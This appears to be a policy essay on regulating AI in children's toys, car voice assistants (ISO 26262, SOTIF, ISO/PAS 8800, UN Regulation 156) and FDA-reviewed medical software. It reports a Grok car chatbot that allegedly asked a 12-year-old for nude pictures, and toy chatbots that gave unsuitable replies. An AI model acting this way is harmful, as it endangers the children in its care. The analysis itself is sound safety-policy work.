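In the final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 867* reproduces, the two-sentence central section bans making or selling a toy that includes a "companion chatbot", offering one to a retailer, or possessing one with intent to sell it. The section expires on January 1, 2031. It includes no test that a toymaker could pass to get an exemption.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a similar five-year ban on November 24, 2026 (Hughes, *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*, 2026). The legislature had passed it in June. Neither ban took effect in time for that year's holiday shopping.

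| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 1, 2027 | February 22, 2027 |
| Length | Four years | Five years |
| Toys for | Children under 16 | Children aged 12 and under |
| Type of AI | Companion chatbots | Embedded or integrated AI chatbots |
| Penalty | Civil liability | Civil fines of up to $15,000 per day for each violation |

California's penalties are the less certain of the two. Violators would face the same civil liability as companies that break the state's existing rules on companion chatbots, according to a legislative summary quoted in California Family Council's *SB 867*. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 867 (Padilla)* (2026), an April analysis of an earlier version of the bill, predicted lawsuits in which people could seek damages, legal fees and a court order to stop the violation.

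The definitions may also cause disputes. According to CalMatters, California's law counts a chatbot as a companion if it gives human-like, adaptive responses and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. A toymaker could argue that a robot cannot sustain a relationship if it forgets each question after answering it, as Miko 3 mostly did in 2025. If a court agreed, the law would encourage companies to make toys with short memories. PIRG's long conversations with Kumma suggest that such toys might be safer. New York's governor describes the toys in her state's law more broadly, as ones with embedded or integrated AI chatbots.

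In both states, putting a chatbot into a toy triggers a ban instead of a safety review. The bans apply to making and selling toys but do not appear to cover toys that children already own, so a manufacturer could presumably still switch those toys to another language model.

### Ban or review

Hinduja, a researcher who studies how young people use technology, opposed the California bill in August 2026, shortly before it became law. Hinduja's main example is the Kumma bear. PIRG found a problem and publicised it, OpenAI and FoloToy responded, and a safer bear was on sale within weeks, without a ban. Hinduja concludes that FoloToy would respond just as readily to enforceable rules, whereas a ban gives companies no reason to invest in safety, because a toy with conversation transcripts for parents and working controls is as illegal as one with neither.

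Kumma's repair is good evidence that a toymaker can fix such faults quickly once someone points them out, but weaker evidence that public scrutiny protects children in general. FoloToy had already sold the bear to families before a charity happened to buy one and talk to it for up to an hour. In November 2026, a year after Kumma made headlines, PIRG and NBC News found much the same failures in toys from other companies. R.J. Cross, who directs PIRG's work on the subject, told Giella that toymakers had shown for the second year running that they could not always set up the right guardrails.

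Supporters of the bans want makers to prove their toys are safe before selling them. J. Paul Wright of Alliance 4 Children, a British group, told Giella that AI toys have no place in a toy box until someone has independently proven them safe. US law already requires an outside party to certify a toy's paint and small parts before it goes on sale. Padilla describes the California law as a pause to get the protections right, and Cross sees New York's as time for companies and regulators to work out what role, if any, AI should play in children's lives.

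Hinduja doubts that anyone will use the pause well. A short laboratory session cannot show what a year with a chatbot does to a child, and Hinduja thinks researchers can learn that only while the toys are in homes. This objection seems overstated, because the bans cover two states, and families elsewhere can still buy the toys and researchers can study them there. But Hinduja is right that a ban does not produce research by itself, and the section of California's law that imposes the ban does not require anyone to write the missing standards.

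The bans also don't cover chatbots on phones and tablets, which reach far more children. In a national survey by Hinduja and Justin Patchin, three in five US teenagers had used a conversational chatbot, and nearly half of those users reported at least one harmful experience. A supporter quoted in an analysis for the California State Assembly cites Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide after forming a romantic attachment to a chatbot, and warns that the same technology is now going into toys. That chatbot was not in a toy, so the case is at least as good an argument for regulating apps. The best reason to treat toys separately is the age of their users. A four-year-old is unlikely to have a phone, and Murray and colleagues point out that a talking toy may be one of the first ways a young child gets information from the internet.

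The two sides also disagree about what the harm is, which affects whether a review could work. Hinduja notes that children have always loved teddy bears and told them secrets, which developmental researchers consider healthy. On this view, the new danger is what the bear says back, and standards can address that. Common Sense Media is more worried about the attachment itself. It argues that children aged five and under cannot reliably tell an AI from a person, and that toys which remember a child and call themselves friends could confuse children about relationships. The head of Sesame Workshop, which makes *Sesame Street*, has ruled out an AI-powered Elmo because it might compete with a child's bond with adults. If attachment is the main harm, a toy could pass every test of its replies and still be bad for a three-year-old. Nobody has the long-term data to show which view is right.

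Attachment is a reason for extra caution with the youngest children but a weaker reason to ban toys for 15-year-olds. In *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots*, the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected that California's bill, which then applied to everyone under 18, could cover tutoring tools with an element of play. Lowering the age to 16 only partly addresses this objection, because the federal rules for children's products and New York's ban both stop at 12.

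A review before sale looks like a practical way to catch unsuitable replies, faulty time limits and misheard words. PIRG found most of the problems it reported by testing a few toys with a list of questions and some long conversations. A toymaker or testing laboratory could do the same before release and again whenever the model changes. The Cambridge team's proposals would add tests with children, enforceable standards, and labels showing what a toy records and what age group it was tested for. Until such a review exists, a temporary ban on chatbot toys for young children is defensible, since children lose little by waiting. But the Reason Foundation is right that a ban only postpones the question. If California has no standards in place by January 1, 2031, its law will still expire, and companies will be able to sell the same toys there with no more testing than Kumma had in 2025.

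## Car assistants under ISO 26262 and SOTIF

Carmakers use ISO 26262, first published in 2011, to decide how carefully to develop each electronic function. The standard grades a function by the harm that a fault in it could cause. But a language model can cause harm without any fault, for instance by misunderstanding a request and doing the wrong thing. A newer standard, ISO 21448, covers functions that work as built but are inadequate for the situation, a subject engineers call safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). Both standards were written mainly for brakes, steering and driver assistance, so it is unclear whether either applies to an assistant that mostly talks.

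### Assistants on sale

Carmakers are now putting language models in ordinary family cars. The updated Volvo XC40 comes with Google's Gemini, auto connected car news (2026) reported in September. Audi calls the AI assistant in its electric E7X an "empathetic travel companion", according to S&P Global Mobility (2026).

Carmakers differ over what drivers may control by voice. The assistant in the Mercedes-Benz CLA can change the cabin temperature. Some Chinese cars have also let drivers switch off the outside lights, which led to a crash in February 2026. A driver on a highway at night told a Lynk & Co Z20, an electric SUV, to turn off its reading lights. The headlights went out and the car hit a guardrail, according to Caixin's *Smart Car That Mistakenly Turned Off Headlights Sparks Safety Debate* (2026). The driver had tried and failed to turn the headlights back on, according to Global Times'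 *Lynk & Co moves swiftly to fix voice-controlled lighting issue* (2026).

This incident is unusually well documented. Ismail (2026), in *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command*, cites a dashcam video of the crash and a post in which a Lynk & Co executive, Mu Jun, confirmed it. The people in the car seemed to be talking normally afterwards. The day after the crash, Mu announced a software update that lets drivers turn off the headlights only by hand while the car is moving. No one has reported whether the assistant used a language model, so the crash is not evidence about language models specifically, but a language model with the same access to the lights could make the same mistake.

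Owners of other cars then tried similar commands. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that Zeekr cars and the Deepal S05 obeyed "turn off all lights" while moving, but Tesla's and Xiaomi's cars required the driver to park first. Ismail notes that some models refused a specific command to turn off the headlights but accepted a vaguer one about all the lights. Developers had apparently blocked only the more obvious command. Blocking particular wordings is harder with a language model, because it is meant to understand any wording.

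The other widely reported incident involved only words. In October 2025 a Toronto mother, Farah Nasser, told CBC News that the Grok chatbot in her Tesla had asked her 12-year-old son for nude pictures during a conversation about soccer. *Elon Musk's Grok AI reportedly asked Toronto boy to send nudes* (MobileSyrup, 2025) reports that CBC could not verify the conversation. Nasser said that both the adult-content setting and the children's mode were off. Her son had chosen a personality called Gork, which the menu described only as a "lazy male".

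Grok reached Canadian Teslas that month through a software update, months after American ones, according to AutoGuide's *Tesla's Dashboard Grok AI Makes An Inappropriate Request To Kids*. A family could therefore own a car for years before a chatbot is added to it. Grok's policy says it is not directed at children under 13. OpenAI's policy said much the same while its models were running in toys. But children often ride in cars, and a dashboard microphone can pick up their voices.

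### How much attention a conversation takes

An assistant can distract the driver even when everything it says is correct. Monk, Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent*, measured this distraction on public roads in Maryland. They recruited 32 drivers, aiming for usable data from 24, and had them talk to Gemini Live, the spoken version of Google's model, through the car's screen. A small device on the driver's collarbone buzzed every three to five seconds, and the driver had to respond by pressing a switch worn on one finger. Drivers whose minds are busy respond late or miss the buzz.

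| Task while driving | Buzzes missed | Average glance at the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Following route guidance only | 29% | 0.58 seconds |
| Hands-free phone call | 43% | 0.60 seconds |
| One question to Gemini Live | 45% | 0.70 seconds |
| Longer conversation with Gemini Live | 43% | 0.63 seconds |
| Sums and word memory test | 52% | 0.48 seconds |

Talking to Gemini therefore took about as much attention as a phone call. The load did not rise during longer conversations, at least up to 14 exchanges or six minutes. The glances were well under the two-second limit in the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) guidelines. The guidelines also say that at least 85% of drivers should be able to finish a task while looking away for less than 12 seconds in total. Single questions met this criterion, but longer conversations did not, even though drivers looked away for an average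 total of about 10 seconds.

Monk and colleagues conclude that the results support using such assistants in cars. Their argument depends on the comparison with hands-free phone calls. In experiments, these calls slow drivers' reactions, but studies that recorded everyday driving have not found that the calls cause more crashes, perhaps because drivers slow down or stop talking when the road gets difficult. It is unclear whether drivers would do the same with an assistant that keeps asking questions.

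The experiment has limits. Two of the five researchers work for Google and the others for Exponent, a consulting firm. All the drivers were 60 or younger and used voice assistants at least three times a week, and the route avoided highways. Monk and colleagues acknowledge that the buzzer test doesn't distinguish well between moderately demanding tasks, so Gemini may be somewhat more or less distracting than a call. The result applies only to the version they tested. A new model that gives longer answers might hold a driver's attention for longer, even though nothing in the car has changed.

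*ChatGPT on the Road* (2025) reports that drivers controlled their speed and lane position more steadily with a ChatGPT-based assistant than in the study's two comparison conditions. Their questions to the assistant are at least as relevant to a safety review as this benefit. Drivers asked for guidance on driving 19 times, and one asked whether it was all right to overtake the vehicle ahead. A reviewer would want to know what the assistant answered and whether it had any sensor data about the road.

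### How ISO 26262 grades a hazard

An ISO 26262 analysis begins with the item definition, which describes one vehicle function, the parts that provide it and their connections to everything else. AUTOSAR, a partnership of car companies that develops a common software design, works through a simplified case for low-beam headlights in its *Safety Use Case Example* (2025). The item in this example includes the light switch, the ignition signal, a control unit, the lamps and the driver's warning display.

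Next comes the hazard analysis. Engineers list the ways in which the function could fail, such as by stopping or by starting when nobody asked for it, and combine each failure with driving situations. A failure in a particular situation is a hazardous event. Kugler Maag, a consultancy, gives the example of lights that go out on a winding country road in the dark. Engineers then rate each event on three scales:

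- **Severity (S)** runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries.
- **Exposure (E)** runs from E0 to E4 and measures how common the driving situation is, not how often the part fails. By duration, E3 means between 1% and 10% of driving time, and E4 means more than 10%.
- **Controllability (C)** runs from C0 to C3. C1 means that at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, C2 at least 90%, and C3 fewer than that.

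A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. If none of the ratings is zero, the result depends only on their sum. A sum of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. A lower sum gives QM, for quality management, which means the company's ordinary quality controls are enough. If any rating is zero, the event needs no ASIL.

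The ratings below are illustrative, but the results follow the standard's table.

| Event | S | E | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlights go out on an unlit road | 3 | 3 | 2 | ASIL B |
| The same, but the driver cannot turn them back on | 3 | 3 | 3 | ASIL C |
| Headlights go out on a well-lit city street | 2 | 4 | 1 | ASIL A |
| Assistant reads out the wrong restaurant name | 0 | n/a | n/a | No ASIL |

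A car that leaves an unlit road at speed can kill its occupants, so the severity is S3. Most drivers could brake in a straight line, but perhaps not 99%, so C2 is a reasonable controllability rating. AUTOSAR's example also rates the total loss of low beam as ASIL B and treats a curvy, unlit rural road as the most critical situation. The second row shows how much depends on judgement. If the Lynk & Co driver's failure to restore the lights was typical, an analyst could argue for C3 and a stricter grade.

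The worst event determines the ASIL of the safety goal, which here is to prevent the total loss of low beam. In AUTOSAR's example, the system must deal with a fault within 500 milliseconds, and the safe state is lights on. For instance, the control unit turns the lights on if it loses contact with the ignition signal for more than 200 milliseconds. The ASIL determines how rigorously engineers must design, document and test the parts that achieve the goal. The process ends with tests of the function in a complete vehicle.

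### When the assistant can reach the lights

A language model that only reads out restaurant names can stay outside the scope of ISO 26262 and SOTIF. Once the same model can send a command to the headlights, their item definition is out of date, because the path to the headlights now includes a microphone, speech recognition, the model and the program that carries out its tool calls.

AUTOSAR's control unit turns off the low beam when the driver moves the switch to off. If a voice command produced the same signal as the switch, the control unit would also turn off the light, and its fault protections would not help because it would detect no fault. The carmaker would then have to develop everything that can produce that signal to ASIL B, including the language model. This is hardly possible because ISO 26262 calls for engineers to specify what each piece of software must do and test it against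 those requirements, and nobody can do that for the billions of learned numbers in a language model.

The alternative is to keep the model ungraded and separate it from the graded function. ISO 26262 allows ungraded and graded software in the same system if engineers can show that the ungraded software cannot interfere with the graded software, for example by overwriting its memory, using up its processor time or corrupting its messages. In AUTOSAR's example, the headlight program runs alongside basic software that has no ASIL, so the hardware divides the memory between them.

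But separating the programs does not stop a command that is correctly formed but wrong. To block those, the carmaker needs a gate, a small program developed to ASIL B that checks each request before passing it on. The gate could block any request to turn off the headlights while the car is moving, regardless of the model's output. For this it needs a reliable speed signal but does not need to process language. Lynk & Co's update follows a similar rule, although the company has not said how it implemented the rule. A gate also handles unexpected wording better than a list of forbidden sentences, because it checks the command rather than the driver's words.

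With such a gate, a carmaker could justify treating the model as ungraded for this hazard. The gate works because speed is easy to measure. No similar rule exists for spoken advice, because a program would have to understand the traffic to reliably tell whether "yes, you can overtake" was true.

### Changing and reusing components

The scope section of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the part of ISO 26262 on early development, says that the work on an existing system should depend on the alteration, so a carmaker need not repeat the whole analysis after every change. The carmaker decides how much to redo through an impact analysis, which establishes whether the item is new, modified, or unchanged but in a different environment, and which earlier results no longer hold. Ariane 5 fits the third category because it was a different rocket with almost the same alignment software.

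Under impact analysis, changes to an assistant that may look alike to a customer require different amounts of safety work. Adding a restaurant search tool would require little more than a note explaining why it creates no new hazard. Adding a tool that controls the headlights would require the carmaker to reopen its analysis of the lights. With a reliable gate in place, a new version of the model might require only a check that the gate still receives commands in the expected form. Without the gate, the carmaker would have to retest how the new model handles lighting requests.

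The impact analysis can therefore trigger a review, and the carmaker performs the analysis on its own product. The standard requires other people to check important documents, including the hazard analysis, and calls for greater independence as the ASIL rises. Even the most independent reviewers may work for the same company, as long as they do not report to the department that developed the product.

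Suppliers often develop a component before they know which car it will go into. ISO 26262 calls such a component a safety element out of context. The supplier of a headlight controller might assume, for instance, that the car will send it a speed signal every 20 milliseconds and that the controller will need ASIL B. The supplier writes these assumptions down, and the carmaker checks each one against the vehicle. If one is false, the carmaker or the supplier has to change something.

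A general-purpose language model is also developed out of context, but its developer has not built it to an assumed ASIL or listed what the car must provide. Such a list would help a carmaker, but it would not make the model a graded component, because the developer would still have to show that it met the assumed requirements.

A component's good record can replace some of the missing evidence through what ISO 26262 calls a proven-in-use argument. The component and its conditions of use must be the same as before or very similar, and the carmaker needs a reliable way to learn about failures. The rate of incidents that could violate a safety goal must also be below a set limit, which for ASIL B is one per 100 million hours of operation.

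The length of the record follows from probability. If incidents happen at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in *t* hours is e^(−λt). To be 70% confident that the true rate is below the limit, the carmaker needs enough hours to bring this chance down to 30% when λ equals the limit. For a limit of one incident per 100 million hours, that takes about 120 million hours without an incident. If each car runs for 400 hours a year, 300,000 cars would need a year to collect them.

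Large carmakers sell enough cars to build up this record, but a language model may not stay the same for long enough. If the developer replaced the model every three months, each version would need to run in 1.2 million cars to build up its own record in that time. Conversations on a website would not count towards the total, because they happen under different conditions. Drivers also rarely report that an assistant misunderstood them, so a record might show no incidents only because nobody was collecting reports.

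### SOTIF and misunderstood requests

When a car assistant misunderstands a request, usually nothing has malfunctioned. The microphone, speech recognition and lamp controller can all meet their specifications while the system picks the wrong meaning. ISO 26262 is of limited help here because it covers malfunctions and explicitly excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing has failed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, fills this gap by covering hazards that come from a weakness in the specification or from the limits of the technology.

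The Lynk & Co crash could fall under either standard, depending on its cause. If a coding error had connected the reading lights to the wrong command, that would be a fault, and ISO 26262 would apply. If the software misheard the driver, or correctly followed a rule that should not have let it turn off the headlights of a moving car, SOTIF would apply. Zhang Xiang, of the International Intelligent Vehicle Engineering Association, told Global Times that the problem lay in voice recognition and control logic, which leaves both possibilities open.

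In a SOTIF analysis, engineers look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that expose a weakness in the system and start a dangerous reaction. For a voice assistant, these might include road noise, a regional accent, a passenger talking at the same time or a vague phrase such as "all the lights". If that phrase makes the assistant turn off the headlights, the result is harmless in a garage but dangerous on a dark road, so engineers have to consider the phrase together with the driving situation.

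The SOTIF standard divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. A request to turn off the headlights at night is hazardous and known, and the carmaker can block it. Before February 2026, Lynk & Co presumably didn't know that asking a Z20 to turn off its reading lights was dangerous. The aim is to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios to an acceptable level, and to search for unknown ones until there is good reason to think few remain.

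Engineers can test known scenarios by repeating the dangerous phrase in different voices and at different noise levels. To find unknown ones, they have to explore, for example by asking people who did not design the system to use it freely, or by having another language model generate thousands of ways to ask for less light. Owners who tested their cars after the Lynk & Co crash found new hazardous scenarios within days by talking to the assistants, which carmakers could have done before selling the cars.

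Testing cannot cover every possible sentence, so ISO 21448 also expects the carmaker to watch for problems after the car goes on sale. This monitoring matters more for a language model than for a fixed list of commands, because a new version that fixes some misinterpretations may also misinterpret phrases that used to work. The carmaker would need to repeat its tests of known dangerous phrases after each change to the language model and keep looking for new ones.

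ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse. A driver might ask an assistant with no view of the road whether it is safe to overtake, and the driver in *ChatGPT on the Road* shows that this is realistic. The carmaker might train the assistant to say that it cannot see the traffic. The standard excludes deliberate abuse, such as tricking the assistant into switching off the lights for a video. Misuse can be hard to distinguish from abuse when a child in the back seat discovers that the car obeys silly commands.

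### Does a talking assistant fall within either standard?

ISO 26262 applies to safety-related electronic systems in mass-produced road vehicles. A carmaker has to consider the possible hazards before it can say that a system is not safety-related, so even a simple assistant needs a brief analysis. If the assistant only talks, the analysis will probably find little risk. An engineer might consider a sudden burst of sound at full volume, or an assistant that wrongly says it has turned on the hazard lights. Most drivers could cope with either, and in the second case they could see that the dashboard indicator was unlit.

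Carmakers also have less guidance for rating such cases. SAE's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2018), a widely used companion document from a professional body for vehicle engineers, covers only collisions linked to systems that control the car's motion, so two companies could reasonably rate the same misleading answer differently.

ISO 21448 looks more promising because it does not require a fault. But it is meant for functions that need an accurate picture of the car's surroundings from complex sensors and software, especially emergency braking and automated driving. An assistant that uses the car's cameras to answer questions about traffic is much closer to what the standard describes than one that receives only the driver's words. A carmaker could still apply the method voluntarily to an ordinary chatbot, and the search for triggering conditions would be useful.

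Driver distraction is near the limit of what these standards cover. ISO 21448 recognises that a poorly designed interface can confuse or overload a driver, but it sets no limit on how many buzzes a driver may miss in a distraction test. Monk and colleagues took their two-second limit from guidelines for screens and buttons because NHTSA has not published any for voice systems.

The conversation Nasser reported falls outside both standards. ISO 26262 defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, and its severity ratings refer to a medical scale of injuries. Because an obscene remark to a child will not make a car crash, a carmaker could follow both standards without ever testing what its chatbot tells a 12-year-old. This leaves much the same gap in safety testing for car assistants as for talking toys.

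### ISO/PAS 8800

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which needs less agreement among members than a full standard. ISO must later convert it into a full standard or withdraw it. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 and SOTIF to components that learn from data, and covers their safety requirements, the data used to train and test them, the argument that they are safe enough, and monitoring after release.

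ISO/PAS 8800 would help with some of the problems above. Since nobody can trace each learned number in a model to a requirement, engineers can instead collect evidence about how often the model's output is wrong and how the rest of the car responds. But the document starts from the safety requirements that an analysis of the vehicle has assigned to the AI component. If that analysis assigns none to a talking assistant, the document adds very little.

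It also suits some kinds of AI better than others. A carmaker that trains its own system to detect pedestrians knows what the system is for and can choose the training images, but one that rents a language model has seen almost none of the training data and cannot list all the uses. The simplest solution may still be a gate, so that the safety requirement no longer applies to the model. China may go further. In May 2026, Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that China was planning standards on SOTIF and on the functional safety of AI.

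### Which rules are binding

None of the three ISO documents is itself law, and no US rule requires carmakers to use ISO 26262. But carmakers' contracts often require suppliers to follow it, and a company that ignored it might have trouble defending itself in court after an accident. NHTSA has compared ISO 26262 with five other safety standards and, in a separate project, used the standard's early steps to analyse automated lane centring.

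| Rule or standard | Legal force | Who decides whether a software change needs review |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary, unless a contract or law requires them | The carmaker |
| NHTSA's distraction guidelines | Voluntary | The carmaker |
| UN Regulation 156 | Binding where countries apply it, including the EU and Japan | The carmaker, under a system that an authority has approved |
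| US Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards | Binding in the United States | The carmaker, which certifies its own vehicles |

UN Regulation 156 is the only one of these written specifically for software updates. In the EU, it has applied to new types of car since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. The carmaker must have a documented system for managing updates, which a government authority must certify and recheck at least every three years. Before each update, the carmaker must assess and record whether the new software affects any system that needed official approval, or any other system required for safe driving. It must also record whether the update adds, alters or enables any functions that were not present or enabled when the authority approved that type of car.

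An update that adds a chatbot adds a function, so the carmaker would have to record an assessment. If the chatbot affects no approved system, the carmaker does not need the authority's permission. Headlights need approval, so an update that lets the chatbot control them is more likely to go to the authority, which can then demand new tests or extend the existing approval. ISO 26262 makes a similar distinction, but this one has legal force.

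The regulation may not cover changes to a language model that runs on a remote server. It defines an update as a package that brings software to a new version, and it was written with software in the vehicle in mind. The developer can replace the model without sending anything to the car, so a strict reading might exclude the change even if the assistant then behaves quite differently. A carmaker could close this gap itself by treating a new model as an update wherever it runs.

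Under US self-certification, carmakers declare that their vehicles meet federal standards, and no regulator approves a vehicle before it goes on sale. The country also has no general system for approving later vehicle software changes in advance, though it has one for medical devices. *NHTSA Opens for Comments Changing Headlights for Fewer Glaring Errors* (Walford, 2026) reports that NHTSA plans to modernise Federal Standard 108, which governs vehicle lighting, through negotiated rulemaking. NHTSA could use the revision to specify whether software may turn off a moving car's headlights.

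US law requires more once a problem appears. A carmaker that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days and then fix the cars for free. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall. A fix delivered as an over-the-air software update still counts as a recall and leaves a public record.

Lynk & Co's response shows why the record matters. The company changed its software within about a day but did not formally recall the cars, according to Caixin's summary, and some experts argued that it should have. A fast update protects drivers sooner than a garage visit would, but outsiders then have to trust the company's word that the fix works, and other carmakers may not learn of the hazard unless a video spreads online. Two weeks before the crash, the Chinese government had published a draft mandatory standard requiring physical controls for various essential functions, which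 would let drivers act when the software misunderstands them.

Recalls would probably not help in a case like Nasser's. US vehicle safety law mainly covers crashes and the injuries they cause, so NHTSA could act against an assistant that turned off the headlights, and perhaps against one that badly distracted drivers. It would have much weaker grounds to order a recall over what a chatbot said to a child in the back seat.

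## When a software change to a US medical device needs new review

Unlike US carmakers, makers of many medical devices need the FDA's permission before they sell a changed version. They usually get it by filing a 510(k) to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the FDA agrees, it clears the device for sale. AECL made this kind of filing for the Therac-25. The riskiest devices need a fuller review called premarket approval, and many simple ones are exempt from filing.

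### The legal threshold

A federal regulation, 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), gives two conditions, and either one obliges the manufacturer to file a new 510(k):

- The change could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device.
- The change is a major change in the device's intended use.

The word "could" makes the first condition broad, so a company may have to file even if it expects no harm. A company that changes its software to get significantly better results for patients will probably have to file too, because an improvement can count as a significant effect on the device. If a company has to file, it cannot sell the changed version until the FDA clears it.

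The regulation does not define "significantly" or "major", and the FDA admits that manufacturers sometimes interpret these words differently than it does. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) is meant to reduce these disagreements with a flowchart and worked examples. Unlike the regulation, this guidance is not binding, but a company that ignored the flowchart would need a good explanation.

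### The FDA's questions about software

The flowchart starts with two kinds of change that rarely need a filing. The first strengthens cybersecurity and has no other effect on the device, and the second only returns the software to the specification that the FDA last cleared. In one of the FDA's examples, a laboratory system cuts off a sample's identification number at a stray percent sign, so "12345%678" becomes "12345" and a result could go to the wrong patient. The cleared specification already covered such characters, so the manufacturer can fix the error without filing. If the fix required rewriting the specification, the manufacturer would move on to the flowchart's next question.

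The manufacturer has to file for a new review if a software change creates or alters a hazard or one of its causes, the harm could be serious, and the cleared device has no effective protection against it. Serious harm includes any injury that needs professional medical treatment. For example, a company adds a new calculated measure to a brain activity monitor. Errors in the existing measures could already mislead a doctor, but an error in the new calculation is a new cause of misdiagnosis, and the cleared monitor has no protection against it.

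The FDA points out that traditional statistics cannot give the probability of a software failure, because such failures tend to be systematic, meaning that the same conditions produce the same error every time. If a company cannot estimate how likely the harm is, the FDA wants it to judge the risk by severity alone. This makes it hard for a company to avoid a filing by arguing, as AECL did with its estimate of one in 100 billion, that a fatal error is improbable.

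The manufacturer then considers the device's protections against harm, which the FDA calls risk controls. A change that adds or alters a control needed to prevent serious harm probably requires a new 510(k), even if it makes the device safer. In the FDA's example, a company makes a pump that delivers drugs into a vein and replaces its single blockage alarm with two, so the nurse knows whether the blockage is above or below the pump. The company has to file because patients depend on the alarm. A company doesn't have to file if it only adds a backup to a control that already works well.

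The last question is whether the change could significantly affect clinical performance. The FDA gives the example of a company that speeds up a laboratory analyser. If the company gains 20% by giving each sample less time to react, it has to file for a new review, because the shorter reaction time might change the test result. If it gains 5% by moving samples to the testing area faster, it only has to document the change, because this does not affect the result.

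Some changes require judgment beyond the flowchart. A company that completely rewrites a core algorithm, such as the one that controls a pump's motor, may have to file even if its performance claims and the risks it identifies stay the same. The FDA reasons that a rewrite can affect performance indirectly.

### Cumulative changes, tests and records

A manufacturer must compare the changed device with the version in its most recently cleared 510(k), even if it has changed the software many times since. Otherwise, a company could make twenty small changes, judge each one insignificant compared with the previous version, and end up selling a device very different from the one the FDA cleared. Under this rule, it must file a new 510(k) once the combined effect of the changes is significant.

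If a manufacturer's assessment finds that a change could significantly affect safety, the manufacturer must submit a new 510(k), even if the changed device passes every routine test. AECL's misplaced trust in its own tests of the Therac-25 illustrates why passing tests is not enough. If a company decides not to file and a test then gives an unexpected result, it has to go through the flowchart again.

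Even when a software change doesn't need new FDA review, the manufacturer must review, approve and document it, and show the records to an FDA investigator on request. The manufacturer should also know which versions of off-the-shelf software its device contains. A new version of the quality rule behind these duties, based on the international standard ISO 13485, took effect in February 2026, according to the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), a companion guide for non-software changes. The FDA considers the new requirements substantially similar to the old ones.

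The manufacturer therefore makes the first decision, as it does under ISO 26262. The FDA may never see a decision not to file unless it inspects the company. Once the company files, though, an outside body examines the evidence and can refuse to let the company sell the new version.

### A glucose app gets a language model

A hypothetical example shows how these rules apply to language models. (The FDA has also cleared UpDoc, a real device that includes one.) A phone app receives readings from a glucose sensor worn by someone with diabetes. The FDA has cleared the app to display and explain the readings. It has 40 fixed messages, all approved by doctors. If glucose falls to 62 milligrams per decilitre, below the usual lower limit of 70, the app advises the user to eat fast-acting sugar and check again in 15 minutes. The manufacturer now wants a language model to write the messages, so that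 the app can take account of the user's meals and answer follow-up questions.

Adding the language model is more than a security fix, and it departs from the cleared specification, which was a list of 40 messages. The old app might have shown the wrong message because of a coding error, but the model adds a new cause of bad advice. For example, it could tell someone whose glucose is low to take insulin, which would lower it further and might lead to a seizure or death. Doctors approved each of the old messages, but they cannot approve sentences the model has not yet written. The manufacturer therefore needs a new 510(k). It would still have to file if it added a filter to block advice about insulin, because the filter would be a new control against serious harm.

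It is less clear whether the intended use has changed. If the manufacturer advertises that the app can work out how much insulin to take with a pizza, the app's use has moved from explaining readings to recommending treatment. But users may ask that question even if the manufacturer never mentions it, and a language model will often try to answer. The manufacturer could argue that the intended use has not changed, and a reviewer could reply that the question was foreseeable. If the FDA decided that the app had a new intended use, it could find that the app was no longer substantially equivalent to the old one. The manufacturer might then need a De Novo request, the route for new kinds of device with no equivalent on the market.

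It can also be unclear whether a more cautious design needs new review. The manufacturer could keep all 40 messages and let the model add only a sentence of encouragement below each one. "You're doing great today!" under a low-glucose warning could persuade someone to ignore the warning, but the manufacturer might conclude that encouragement cannot seriously hurt anyone. The FDA encourages companies to discuss such grey areas with its staff before they decide.

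### Replacing one model version with another

Suppose the FDA clears the new app with version A of the language model and two protections. The app still shows the doctors' fixed message when the reading is below 70, and a filter blocks any insulin dose at all other times. A year later, the manufacturer wants to use version B, which is cheaper and writes more clearly. The app's screens and claims stay the same.

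| Question | Fixed messages to language model | Version A to version B |
|---|---|---|
| Is it only a security fix? | No | No |
| Does it only restore the cleared specification? | No | No |
| Does it create or alter a cause of serious harm without effective protection? | Yes | Depends on whether the filter works as well with version B |
| Does it require a new or altered control against serious harm? | Yes | Only if the manufacturer has to change the filter or safety instructions |
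| Could it significantly affect clinical performance? | Probably | Possibly |
| New 510(k)? | Yes | A matter of judgement |

The fixed message works with any model, because the app shows it without calling the model. The filter is less dependable. If version A always wrote doses as "2 units" and version B sometimes writes "a couple of units", a filter that looks for numbers will miss some doses. The manufacturer could improve the filter or add a sentence to the system prompt, but either change would alter a control against serious harm, which suggests that a new filing is needed.

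Two of the FDA's examples lead to different answers for version B. In one, a supplier releases a new version of a blood-oxygen sensor, and the maker of a patient monitor has to change its software to recognise the new version number. The sensor's specifications stay the same, so the monitor's maker only has to document the change. In the other, a manufacturer rewrites a core algorithm, which may need a new 510(k) even if the claims stay the same. A company that wanted to avoid a filing could compare version B to the new sensor, while a more cautious company would compare it to the rewritten algorithm. The second comparison seems better because the model writes the explanations that the app exists to provide, and no specification fixes what version B will write. The manufacturer therefore cannot show that version B matches version A in the way that a sensor supplier can.

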